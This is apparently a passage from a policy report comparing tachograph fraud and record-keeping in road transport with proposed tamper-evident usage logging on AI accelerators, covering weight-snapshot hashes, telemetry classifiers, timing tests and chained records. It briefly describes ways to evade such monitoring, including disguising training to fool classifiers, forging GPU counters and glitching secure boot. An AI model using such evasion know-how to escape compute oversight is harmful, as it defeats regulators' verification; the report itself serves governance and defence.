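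| British authorities, reported informally by European police and inspection networks | Fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of roadside checks |

The police and inspection networks also told the Commission that misuse of driver cards accounted for about 40% of tachograph fraud. They attributed around 30% of tachograph offences to magnets and other devices that interfere with the motion signal.

The Commission estimated that 180,000 vehicles on the road broke the driving, rest or tachograph rules and that 45,000 broke the tachograph rules, assuming rates of 5% and 2%. But applying those rates to the review's own figure of about six million vehicles with tachographs gives 300,000 and 120,000.

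In 2021–2022, manipulation and misuse made up 6% of roadside offences, up from 4% in the previous two years. That 6% was about 92,000 offences, or 26 for every 1,000 vehicles checked. The category includes misuse as well as deliberate manipulation, so the rate of tampering is again uncertain and could be much lower.

National percentages can be even less informative. Manipulation and misuse made up 39% of roadside offences in Malta, the highest share in the EU, but Malta's breakdown by type of tachograph covered only 22 vehicles.

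Manipulation's share of offences may understate its importance. The European Commission pointed out in 2011 that a driver with a manipulated tachograph has probably exceeded the driving limits many times. An officer who finds the manipulation records a tachograph offence, but may lack reliable data to prove the driving-time offences.

### What the 2011 review found wrong

The review found weaknesses in the equipment, the workshops and the checks. Seals did not have to meet a common standard. Some were fragile or easy to forge, and anyone could buy fake ones online. Some companies sealed parts that didn't need a seal to avoid fines from officers who didn't know the rules, which made real tampering harder to recognise.

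Checks for duplicate driver cards also had gaps. Portugal and Denmark had not yet joined Tachonet, the system for catching drivers who apply for a second card, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of requests.

The authorities had chosen workshops for digital tachographs from among those that already serviced paper ones. They tried to exclude workshops with a history of fraud, which the Joint Research Centre estimated made up around 30%. Audits rarely caught dishonest workshops. A better method, which Dutch inspectors sometimes used, was to ask a workshop to repeat a calibration immediately and then compare the results.

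Officers' training varied just as much. Initial training lasted 5 hours in Estonia and 100 in Slovakia, and only 20 of the 29 authorities studied had finished training their officers by 2009. Britain carried out most of its checks with 258 well-trained officers, while France used 3,500 and Germany 5,937.

Slow downloads limited how much of the record officers read at the roadside. Copying a driver card took one to five minutes, but copying a vehicle unit typically took 15 to 60. Officers therefore often checked only the card, although the vehicle unit held a year of data and contained more evidence of fraud.

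Officers who found strong signs of fraud could not always secure the evidence. In France, a lorry stopped at night might have to wait until the next day for a workshop inspection. If officers didn't immobilise it, the driver could remove the manipulation device overnight. Only 15 member states had laws that explicitly allowed officers to immobilise a vehicle for such offences.

Later reforms dealt with several of these problems, including the audits of workshops. New rules from the European Commission (2024) require initial and continuing training for officers, with practical experience and classroom teaching. But in the most recent statistics, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs had fallen from 20,058 to 17,081 in two years. Officers had 8,336 sets of equipment for analysing the data, down from about 13,000, and Romania and Slovenia reported having none.

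### What offence counts can and cannot show

An offence count depends on who inspectors check, how closely they look and how they count what they find. In Belgium, for example, checks on lorries and buses fell from 29,190 in 2015 to 20,456 in 2025, while the number of offences rose by 75% to 6,760, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026). The rate rose from about 13 to 33 offences per 100 checks.

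Belgian drivers and companies may have become less law-abiding, but inspectors may also have become better at choosing whom to stop. The year 2025 was also the first with the 56-day roadside window, and an officer who can check twice as many days will probably find more offences even if drivers behave as before.

Offence rates can be much higher in individual operations. Transport Online's *230 vrachtwagens gecontroleerd in Tirol* (2026) describes a large international check on a motorway in Tyrol, Austria, where officers found 617 driving and rest offences among 188 drivers. That is 3.3 per driver, eight times the EU average of 0.4 at roadside checks in 2021–2022. The longer window and the choice of vehicles may each explain part of the difference. The article gives no figure for manipulated tachographs.

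The directive requires officers to vary the time and place of roadside checks and not to discriminate by nationality, but also to check high-risk companies more often. This targeting should help them find more offenders with the same number of checks, but it makes the results less representative. The European Commission warned in 2011 against applying the rate among checked vehicles to the whole fleet, because experienced officers tend to pick suspicious lorries.

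Undetected offences cause an error in the other direction. If a manipulated sensor makes driving look like rest and the officer doesn't notice, the statistics show a driver who obeyed the law. A lost file may add one records offence to the total, but any driving offences it would have shown go uncounted. A country where companies lose many records could therefore appear to have fewer tired drivers than one where companies keep them all.

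Apart from any mistakes by inspectors, offence counts give a minimum for the number of offences committed. They can also help identify companies or types of offence that need attention. To estimate how many companies comply, inspectors would have to choose vehicles at random and examine each one thoroughly, including its motion sensor. To measure compliance with the download rule, they would also need to record when each company copied its data and whether the device had already overwritten any of it.

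## How much usage data can an AI accelerator hold, and where would the rest go?

An AI accelerator could store short summaries of its own use for years, but it has no room for regular copies of the model it is training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that the data centre's operator store these copies, while the chip or a trusted server keeps only their hashes. Current GPUs don't do this. They permanently record faults, repairs and running time, but hardly anything about what they computed.

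### Storage on and around the chip

Almost all the memory on an accelerator is working memory, which holds the model and its data during a calculation and loses them when the power goes off. In a product brief for its H100 PCIe card, NVIDIA (2022) lists 80 GB of working memory and 8 megabits (about 1 megabyte) of memory for firmware, the basic software that starts and controls the card. The working memory is roughly 80,000 times larger than the firmware memory.

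Newer GPUs have more working memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists 141 GB for the H200 and 192 GB for the B200.

| Store | Size | Keeps data without power? | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 80 GB (H100) to 192 GB (B200) | No | The programs running on the chip |
| Firmware memory | About 1 MB (H100 PCIe card) | Yes | The manufacturer, which signs the firmware |
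| InfoROM, for settings and fault history | Small | Yes | The GPU's driver and firmware |
| Drives in the server | Terabytes | Yes | The operator |
| Other storage in the data centre | As much as the operator buys | Yes | The operator |

The server around the accelerator has far more room. In *Part II* of a series on hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that each tray in NVIDIA's 72-GPU NVL72 rack has eight drive slots, some of which may be empty. But the operator owns the server and can delete or replace anything on its drives, so a record is safest if it is small enough to stay somewhere the operator can't change it.

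### What GPUs already record permanently

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a small permanent store called the infoROM, which holds configuration and state data, according to the manual for NVIDIA's monitoring tool nvidia-smi. The GPU saves "blackbox" data there, including a running total of time in use. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference page for programmers, this total is the number of seconds that the GPU's driver (the software through which the server uses the GPU) has been loaded.

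NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines the total as a single whole number. In the usual 32-bit format, which takes four bytes, it could count seconds for 136 years. A running total like this never fills the memory, but it contains no dates or detail.

The counter could still be useful to an inspector. If an operator claims that a GPU has been in a warehouse for the six months since the last inspection, but the counter has risen by 150 days, the claim is false. The counter can't prove that the GPU did any work, because it also rises when the driver is loaded and the GPU is idle.

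Other permanent records concern the working memory:

- **Errors.** The GPU keeps lifetime counts of memory errors. NVIDIA's tool can't clear these counts on GPUs of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, or later.
- **Repairs.** The GPU can replace failing rows of memory with spare ones, up to 512 times. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, these repairs last for the life of the GPU. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists separate messages for success and failure in writing a repair to the infoROM.

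Many other faults leave a record only on the server. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* explains that the driver writes numbered error messages to the operating system's log. The operator controls that log, so an inspector couldn't rely on it without other evidence.

The same document describes an optional limit on infoROM wear. If an administrator sets the limit and the driver exceeds it, the driver can't update the infoROM until someone clears the limit. This kind of permanent memory wears out with repeated erasing, so the number of writes matters as well as the storage space. Recording usage every second would mean 31.5 million writes a year, unless the chip collected the records in working memory and saved them in batches.

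The closest thing to a usage record is a feature called accounting mode, which stores statistics for each program that has run on the GPU, including how long it ran. When the list is full, new entries replace the oldest. Accounting mode is useful for an operator who wants to track jobs, but an inspector who doubts the operator can't rely on it, because an administrator has to turn it on and can clear the list at any time.

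These features were designed for maintenance, so they have limited protection against tampering. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging. NVIDIA's tool may block attempts to clear the lifetime error counts, but a skilled attacker might still be able to change them.

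### How much data would usage records produce?

The amount of usage data depends mainly on whether a record summarises the chip's activity or copies its memory. The table assumes that the chip runs all year and that the data is uncompressed. The last column shows how long the records would take to fill 1 megabyte, the size of the H100 card's firmware memory, if that memory were empty, though in practice the firmware needs the space.

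| Record | Size and frequency | Volume per chip per year | Time to fill 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 32 bytes every ten days | 1.2 kB | About 900 years |
| Hourly summary | 64 bytes every hour | 0.56 MB | 1.9 years |
| Summary every second | 64 bytes every second | 2 GB | 4.6 hours |
| Weight snapshot | 80 GB every ten days | 2.9 TB | Doesn't fit |

A 64-byte summary could include a 32-byte hash of the previous summary, made with the common SHA-256 method, so that a missing summary would break the chain of hashes. The other 32 bytes could hold the chip's identity, the time and a count of operations. A digital signature made with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take another 64 bytes. Signing every hourly summary would double the volume of data, but signing once a day would add only 23 kB a year.

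Storage is not an obstacle for hashes or hourly summaries. Five years of hourly summaries take up 2.8 MB, slightly less than the combined firmware memory of three H100 cards if all of it were free. A manufacturer could add that much permanent memory to a new board.

Hourly summaries would also be enough to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 90 days and each performs 400 trillion operations a second. The run would total about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its hourly records would take up 1.4 GB. However, the records might not show whether the chips were working on one model or several.

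Usage summaries recorded every second are too large for the small permanent memories on current cards, but a modest addition, such as a 16 GB flash chip, could hold nearly eight years of them. A year of summaries, about 2 GB, would also take up just 2.5% of an 80 GB working memory, but a power cut would erase them.

Storage is a real limit for snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If the chip copies its entire working memory every ten days, a year of copies takes 36.5 times as much space as the memory itself, or 5.1 TB for an H200 and 7 TB for a B200. These figures are upper limits, because working memory also holds other data, such as intermediate results. If the weights take up only 10 GB, a year of snapshots comes to 365 GB.

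Even the larger volumes would fit in the data centre. An NVL72 tray contains four GPUs, which would produce about 28 TB a year if each had 192 GB of memory, or 3.5 TB for each of eight drives. Ten thousand H100s would produce 29,000 TB a year, which would be expensive to store but technically feasible. The operator could also delete snapshots once inspectors no longer needed them. Keeping only the last 30 days would take an average of 240 GB per H100.

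### Keeping the hash and moving the snapshot

Shavit proposed using snapshots of a model's weights as evidence of large training runs that break a rule, such as a limit on computing power. The weights at any moment depend on the data, settings and random choices used up to that point, so it would be very hard to invent a harmless training run that produced exactly the same weights.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of it, called a shard. In Shavit's design, recording works like this:

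1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware briefly stops the calculation.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the server's ordinary processor, which saves it in storage controlled by the operator.
3. The firmware calculates a hash of the shard.
4. The firmware stores the hash in permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, then waits for confirmation before resuming work.

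The operator also has to keep a "training transcript" with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector who finds a hash can ask for the matching snapshot and transcript. A different snapshot won't match the hash, and if the operator hands over nothing, the inspector still knows from the hash that a snapshot existed. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt.

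Storing hashes on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection, but an inspector then needs access to the chip to read them. If the hashes are sent to a trusted server instead, the server will still have a copy if the chip breaks or disappears. However, a failed connection could then stop the chip from working.

The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Shavit suggests that the firmware have a tiny chance of taking a snapshot at every tick of the chip's clock. On an H100 card running at its top speed of 1,755 MHz, a chance of one in 1.5 quadrillion per tick averages one snapshot every ten days.

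Stopping one chip can hold up all the others in the same training run. An H100 card's connection to the server can carry about 63 GB a second, so copying the chip's 80 GB of memory takes at least 1.3 seconds. If 10,000 chips each save a snapshot every ten days on average, there are 1,000 interruptions a day. If each interruption stops the whole run for 1.3 seconds, the run loses 1.5% of its time. With 100,000 chips it would lose 15%, unless the chips could keep working during the copying or saved only a small part of their memory. Shavit therefore recommends taking snapshots as rarely as the inspections allow.

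Checking the transcript is harder than storing it. Checking it by repeating the whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, and small differences between calculations could prevent an exact match. The operator may also refuse to reveal its data and model. Shavit wanted inspectors to check the transcript without seeing the data or model and without repeating the whole run, but left important parts of the method as open research problems.

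The firmware also needs to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Some accelerators do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way to tell these jobs from AI training, concluding that some chips would have to be exempt. With those chips exempt, the system could show only that the monitored chips hadn't taken part in a forbidden run.

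### The chance of catching a training run

Shavit's design doesn't guarantee a snapshot in any particular week. If a chip takes an average of *f* snapshots a day at random times, the chance of at least one in *T* days is 1 − exp(−*fT*). The term exp(−*fT*) is the chance of none. For one snapshot every ten days, *f* is 0.1, which gives these results:

| Days | Chance of at least one snapshot |
|---|---|
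| 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 60 | 99.8% |

One chip could go a month without taking a snapshot, but a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips. Inspectors can therefore check a random sample, and they need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run.

Shavit considers an operator with 100,000 H100s that plans a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 314 chips could complete the run in a year, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of having taken part. Multiplying this by the 95% chance that a chip saved a snapshot in the past 30 days gives a 0.298% chance that a single inspection catches the run. If 771 inspections are spread over the year, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − 0.00298)⁷⁷¹, or about 10%. Inspectors would therefore have about a 90% chance of catching the run by checking fewer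 than 1% of the chips.

Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator, because inspectors have more time to find each chip. A smaller training run is much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that catching a run the size of the one for the 2020 language model GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would require 24,300 inspections a year at the same company.

A snapshot from before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises the 90% chance of detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. If the rule forbids runs above 10²⁵ operations, inspectors could set the system to detect runs above half that amount.

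Applying the same formula to other snapshot frequencies shows how storage can replace inspections, again for 100,000 H100s and a run of 10²⁵ operations:

| Average time between snapshots | Chance of one in 30 days | Storage per chip per year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost 100% | 29 TB | 730 |
| 10 days | 95% | 2.9 TB | 770 |
| 20 days | 78% | 1.5 TB | 940 |
| 50 days | 45% | 0.6 TB | 1,620 |

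Compared with snapshots every ten days, daily snapshots would take ten times as much storage but reduce inspections by only 5%. Snapshots every 20 days would take half as much storage but require 22% more inspections. An operator might accept the extra inspections, especially if each snapshot interrupts the work of many chips.

Besides reading the hashes, an inspector would compare the chip's serial number with the one requested, to make sure the operator hadn't sold the chip or substituted another, and look for signs of tampering. These physical checks would be necessary even if every hash went to a trusted server, because someone with unlimited access to a chip might disable its logging.

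Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspections grows with the number of chips, so 30 million chips would need about three times as many.

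### Counting operations as the chip works

A count of operations takes far less space than a snapshot. It also measures the size of a training run directly, but doesn't record anything about the data or the model.

Petrie and Aarne include counting in their design for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a system that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips without revealing trade secrets. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the report. The design adds a "Guarantee Processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its use follows agreed rules. It also adds a "Secure Enclosure" around the hardware that reveals tampering and, in stricter versions, permanently disables the accelerator if someone tries to break in.

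In the most robust version, the Guarantee Processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator, so inspectors don't have to trust the accelerator's own records of its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into the network card, which connects the accelerator to others. Because training runs use many accelerators, the Guarantee Processors would communicate with one another over encrypted connections. The report's detailed example of how the system could verify training involves counting across several accelerators.

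The count itself would need only eight bytes of memory if it used large enough units. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 64-bit counter of single operations would reach its maximum in about five hours, while one that counted in trillions of operations would take hundreds of millions of years.

The design could reduce storage further by checking rules automatically as the accelerator works. If the rule were a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the system could keep only the running total and a signed statement that the developer had stayed below the limit. This would also help protect the developer's secrets, since no auditor would have to look at the model. But the statement might be useless if a government later wanted to know whether the same run had broken a different rule.

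### Reading the GPU's counters every second

Another approach uses measurements that GPUs already provide. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are
- how much memory is in use
- power consumption and temperature
- the speeds of the processor and memory clocks
- the amount of data entering and leaving through the main connection to the server

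These readings don't include the model, its training data or the program, and collecting them didn't measurably slow the GPU. The nine values, at four bytes each, and an eight-byte timestamp would take 44 bytes, so they would fit in the 64-byte record in the table of data volumes.

The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included AI training, the use of finished AI models, scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers taught a computer program, called a classifier, to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and mistook 3.1% of other runs for training.

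They also tested the classifier against 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the processor, mixing training with other work and imitating cryptocurrency mining. They left each family out of the classifier's training data before testing it on that family. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, including on disguises designed with knowledge of earlier versions of the classifier, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises. An operator that found such a disguise could therefore hide a substantial share of its training.

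The classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings (98.15%) as with 30 seconds (98.21%). The chip could therefore store five seconds of readings from a random moment in each hour, which would take 2.8 MB a year instead of the 2 GB needed for continuous readings. Storing only the classifier's yes-or-no answer for each hour would take 1.1 kB a year, but inspectors couldn't recheck the answers later with a better classifier.

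Frequent checks would make false alarms more of a problem. A chip that never did any training would produce about 270 false alarms a year if 3.1% of its hourly checks were wrong. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many hours and chips, or set a stricter threshold and risk missing more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer who rents its GPUs, because the customer doesn't control the underlying system. The assumption is much less safe when the operator is being inspected. The GPU would then need hardware that prevented the operator from switching off, changing or faking the readings.

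Another 2026 proposal is an open archive where publicly funded computing centres would publish these readings with a description of each job. Researchers could use it to test classifiers on large, real training runs, which private companies might not want to describe. A centre with 10,000 accelerators, each producing 64 bytes a second, would add about 20 TB a year. Participation would be voluntary and the readings would come from the centres' own software, so the archive would help researchers develop classifiers but wouldn't reveal activity that an operator wanted to hide.

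### Timing tests for an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues looked for ways to monitor a GPU when inspectors can't trust its counters or the server. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long it takes to answer. If the GPU is busy with a large AI model, the answer should take longer.

The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle on two NVIDIA GPUs, the older T4 and the H100. Three of them make the GPU do extra calculations, and the answers took longer when the chip was also doing other AI work. Different puzzles were sensitive to activity in different parts of the processor. For example, one based on multiplying large tables of numbers used the circuits that do most of the calculations in modern AI models. But running these puzzles continuously increased power consumption and noticeably slowed the AI models.

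The fourth test checks what is in the working memory. The inspector fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times sends a query that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data are still there. If the operator has moved them to the server's memory to make room for a large AI model, the GPU has to fetch them over a slower connection.

In 550 tests, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's memory rather than the GPU's. In a separate test, a language model with 72 billion parameters left too little room in the GPU's memory for the inspector's data, and the answer was visibly delayed.

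These tests hardly reduced the GPU's speed or increased its power consumption, but the random data would take up three-quarters of an 80 GB card's memory. That could make sense for a chip that was supposed to be idle or running only small models, but a company with permission to train large models would lose most of its chips' memory.

The test needs almost no storage on the accelerator for past results, because the outside computer can record them. The wait between questions was random, up to two minutes, so questions would average about one a minute. At 64 bytes per result, a year of tests would take 34 MB. But if nobody sent a question last month, a later test can't show how the GPU would have answered then.

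Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or calculate how often their tests would raise a false alarm or miss real activity. They present the measurements as clues that could support other evidence, not as proof of what a GPU has computed.

### What exists and what is only a design

| System | Current state |
|---|---|
| Permanent counts of errors and running time | In NVIDIA products |
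| Rolling list of programs run on the GPU | In NVIDIA products; the administrator can turn it off or clear it |
| Classifier using the GPU's nine readings | Researchers have built and tested it; the readings still need protection from tampering |
| Timing and memory tests | Researchers have built and tested them; error rates unknown |
| Firmware that saves snapshots and hashes | Design from 2023 |
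| Guarantee Processor that counts operations | Design from 2025; a prototype that measures power exists |
| Open archive of GPU readings | Proposal from 2026 |

Some of the security features that Shavit's design needs already exist. The H100, for example, supports secure boot, which lets a device run only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Shavit would use this to prevent operators from installing firmware that doesn't log. The chip would also have to reject older signed versions, since NVIDIA has already released firmware that takes no snapshots.

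Petrie and Aarne consider software and firmware the fastest ways to introduce monitoring, but the least secure. A company could add software to existing servers without the chipmaker's help. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such systems to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Firmware is harder to replace, but the manufacturer would normally have to write and sign it. Even then, an attacker might get past secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

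Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be slower but could provide stronger protection. Building the Guarantee Processor into the accelerator would provide the best security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that older accelerators would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. On that estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, monitored chips would have replaced the old ones by some time between 2030 and 2034.

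## Would a download-and-keep rule work for AI accelerators?

A download-and-keep rule could work for companies that a regulator can inspect and punish, as long as their accelerators produce records that the companies can't alter. It would be much weaker against a government that runs its own chips, and it would miss chips already sold without recording equipment. No law or bill appears to require usage records from accelerators, and nobody appears to have published a comparison with tachographs, so the design and comparison here are this report's own analysis.

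### What lawmakers want to record

The closest US proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are rather than what they compute. It is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require exporters to adopt security measures such as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

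*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a later version, offered for the annual defence bill. It would let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported AI chips, with the location and current user of each. The register wouldn't have to show how a chip is used, and the rules wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. Later reviews could consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and these might include usage records.

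The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to add it and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. Scott had not previously signalled support for such measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

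Even location tracking has caused a dispute about what is technically possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. A proposal for usage records would probably meet similar objections.

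Existing rules on the size of training runs rely on figures from developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking such figures. The survey looks for precedents in nuclear, chemical weapons and financial regulation, but not in road transport.

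### A design with numbers

Suppose that every accelerator writes a 64-byte record for each minute it has power:

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 32 | Hash of the previous record |
| 8 | Serial number of the chip |
| 4 | Number of the record |
| 4 | Time |
| 8 | Running total of operations since the chip was new, in trillions |
| 4 | Job number, supplied by the developer |
| 4 | Average power and network traffic |

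In this example, the manufacturer gives each chip 16 MB of permanent memory for usage records. The operator must download the records every 90 days and keep the copies for three years, because a government may not hear about a training run until long after it ends. The memory size and both periods are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts of the rule work together.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
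|---|---|---|
| Data per chip per day | 64 bytes × 1,440 minutes | 92 kB |
| Time the memory covers | 16 MB ÷ 92 kB | 174 days |
| Memory margin | 174 ÷ 90 | 1.9 |
| One download from 100,000 chips | 90 × 92 kB × 100,000 | 830 GB |
| Three years of records from 100,000 chips | 1,095 × 92 kB × 100,000 | 10 TB |

Ten terabytes fit on one large hard drive, so storage would cost the operator almost nothing. Wear would not be a problem either, because the chip would overwrite its whole memory only about twice a year.

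A margin of 1.9 is slightly too small to cover a missed download. If the operator misses the download due on day 90 and makes the next on day 180, the chip has already overwritten the first six days of records. An interval of 86 days would avoid this, and so would 17 MB of memory. To match the vehicle unit's margin of 4.1, the operator would have to download every 42 days or the chip would need 34 MB, enough for a year.

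The download deadline can be the same for everyone, but inspectors should visit at unpredictable times. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, since a company that knows the date can move evidence beforehand. An inspector who arrives unannounced can read the records on a sample of chips and compare them with the operator's archive.

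### How chained hashes expose a missing download

A tachograph signs each day's activities separately, so a company can leave out Wednesday's record and the signatures for the other days remain valid. Chaining the records makes such omissions detectable, because each record contains the hash of the one before it, and removing or changing a record breaks the link to the next.

Suppose a chip runs without interruption at 400 trillion operations a second, and the operator downloads its records every 90 days:

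| Download | Records | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1 to 129,600 | 3.1 × 10²¹ operations |
| June | 129,601 to 259,200 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| September | 259,201 to 388,800 | 9.3 × 10²¹ |

The operator hands over the March and September files and says nothing about June. The March file ends at record 129,600 and the September file starts at record 259,201, so the inspector knows that exactly 90 days of records are missing.

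The operator can't fill the gap with an invented file. The first September record contains the hash of record 259,200, so an invented record would have to produce the same hash. That is practically impossible with a modern method such as SHA-256. If the operator finds the real June file, the inspector can check that it matches the records before and after it.

The chain also needs a signature. Anyone can calculate a hash, so an operator could change one record and then recalculate all the later ones. To prevent this, the chip signs the newest record in each download with a secret key that the operator doesn't have, and that one signature protects every earlier record in the chain.

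However, an inspector can't tell from a chain whether its end is missing. If the operator hands over the March and June files and claims that the chip broke in July, there is no later record to check the claim against, so the inspector would need to see the broken chip. An undeclared chip leaves no gap in the records, so the rule also needs a register of chips.

### What carries over from the tachograph?

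| Tachograph | Accelerator | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory requirement in days of average activity | Memory requirement in days with power | Yes, and the calculation is simpler |
| Download interval much shorter than the time the memory covers | 90 days against 174 | Yes, but the margin should be larger |
| Signed downloads | Signed and chained records | Yes |
| Odometer | Running total of operations | Yes, if the operator can't bypass the counter |
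| Protected storage for serious events | Reserved space for signs of tampering | Yes |
| Vehicle unit as a second copy | Chip holds 174 days out of three years | Partly |
| Driver card that follows the driver | Job number supplied by the developer | Partly |
| Roadside checks | Visits to known data centres | Partly; chips in a secret building never pass an officer |

A busy delivery lorry fills its tachograph faster than a long-distance lorry, but an accelerator that writes one record a minute fills its memory at the same rate whether it is busy or idle. The operator therefore can't overwrite old records sooner by running more work. When the chip has no power, it adds no records, so the memory covers a longer period. The recorder would have to share the chip's power supply so that nobody could switch off the recorder and keep computing.

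Time is harder to record reliably on an accelerator than in a lorry, because a tachograph has its own protected clock, while an accelerator may get its time from the operator's server. The regulator could send a signed time and a random number at each download for the chip to add to its chain. The operator could still supply false times between downloads, but couldn't move a record from one 90-day period into another.

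Like an odometer, the running total shows how much use occurred during a gap in the records. In the example, it rises by 3.1 × 10²¹ operations between the end of the March file and the start of the September file. If the same download is missing for 10,000 such chips, together they performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that period, about three times a limit of 10²⁵. The inspector can't tell whether this was one large training run or a hundred smaller jobs, but knows how much computing the operator has to explain.

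Just as the odometer check fails if the motion sensor misses a journey, the running total fails if the operator finds a way to compute without advancing the counter. Inspectors could compare the records with the site's electricity meter, much as tachograph inspectors compare odometer readings with satellite positions. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power, although power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling.

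Serious events would need their own storage, because a record of someone opening the chip's enclosure in January would otherwise be gone by July. Reserving 64 kB would leave room for 1,000 events, such as firmware changes, failed signature checks and signs of physical tampering. The chip could keep the longest and most serious events, as the vehicle unit does, with a count of similar ones. For attempted security breaches, the tachograph keeps only the ten most recent of each type. The chip should also keep the first ten, so that an attacker couldn't erase the record of the original attempt by making more.

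### When the chip no longer has the record

A vehicle unit can serve as a backup for the company's archive for most of the retention period. In the accelerator design, the chip covers only 174 of 1,095 days, or 16%. The operator's file is the only detailed copy of anything older, and the chain can reveal that the file is missing but can't restore it.

The simplest answer is to add memory. Three years of minute-by-minute records take 101 MB per chip, a modest addition to a new circuit board. The chip would then hold a second copy of all these records, and downloads would mainly protect them in case the chip broke down or was sold. Adding memory doesn't work for weight snapshots, which are far too large to keep on the chip.

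Alternatively, the operator could send the regulator the last record of each download, with its signature. At 128 bytes per chip, this comes to 12.8 MB every 90 days for 100,000 chips. The regulator would know how much each chip had computed in every period, and the hashes would prevent the operator from rewriting the details later. If the operator lost the full file, the regulator would still have the total.

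When an AI developer rents chips, the cloud provider often has its own record of their use. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that cloud providers can see how much computing each customer uses. A provider's bills are therefore an outside check on a customer's claims. The bills are much less useful if the developer owns the data centre, because the company under inspection then writes both records.

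### Would the records give away trade secrets?

Minute-by-minute records would show when a developer began a large training run, how many chips it used and when it finished. A competitor could use this to guess when a new model was coming.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check such information, how they would keep it secure and whether collecting it would violate privacy or commercial rights. They recommend that chips collect only a few critical facts, such as weight snapshots or whether a run has exceeded a computing limit, not the training data. But weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so a count of operations seems a safer place to start.

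They also expect some companies to resist even if the records reveal nothing private. Their example is Apple, which in 2016 opposed an FBI demand for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the case, so nobody found out whether the government could have forced Apple to help.

Tachograph law offers a partial solution. The company keeps the detailed files, inspectors ask for the ones they need, and the law restricts how inspectors may use them. An AI regulator could likewise hold only the total for each 90-day period and ask for details when something looked wrong.

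How often the chip signs its records also affects how much the operator has to reveal. To check a single hour in the chain, an inspector needs every record from that hour up to the next signed one, which could be almost 90 days of data. If the chip signed a record every day, the inspector would need at most a day's records. The extra signatures would add only about 6 kB to each download.

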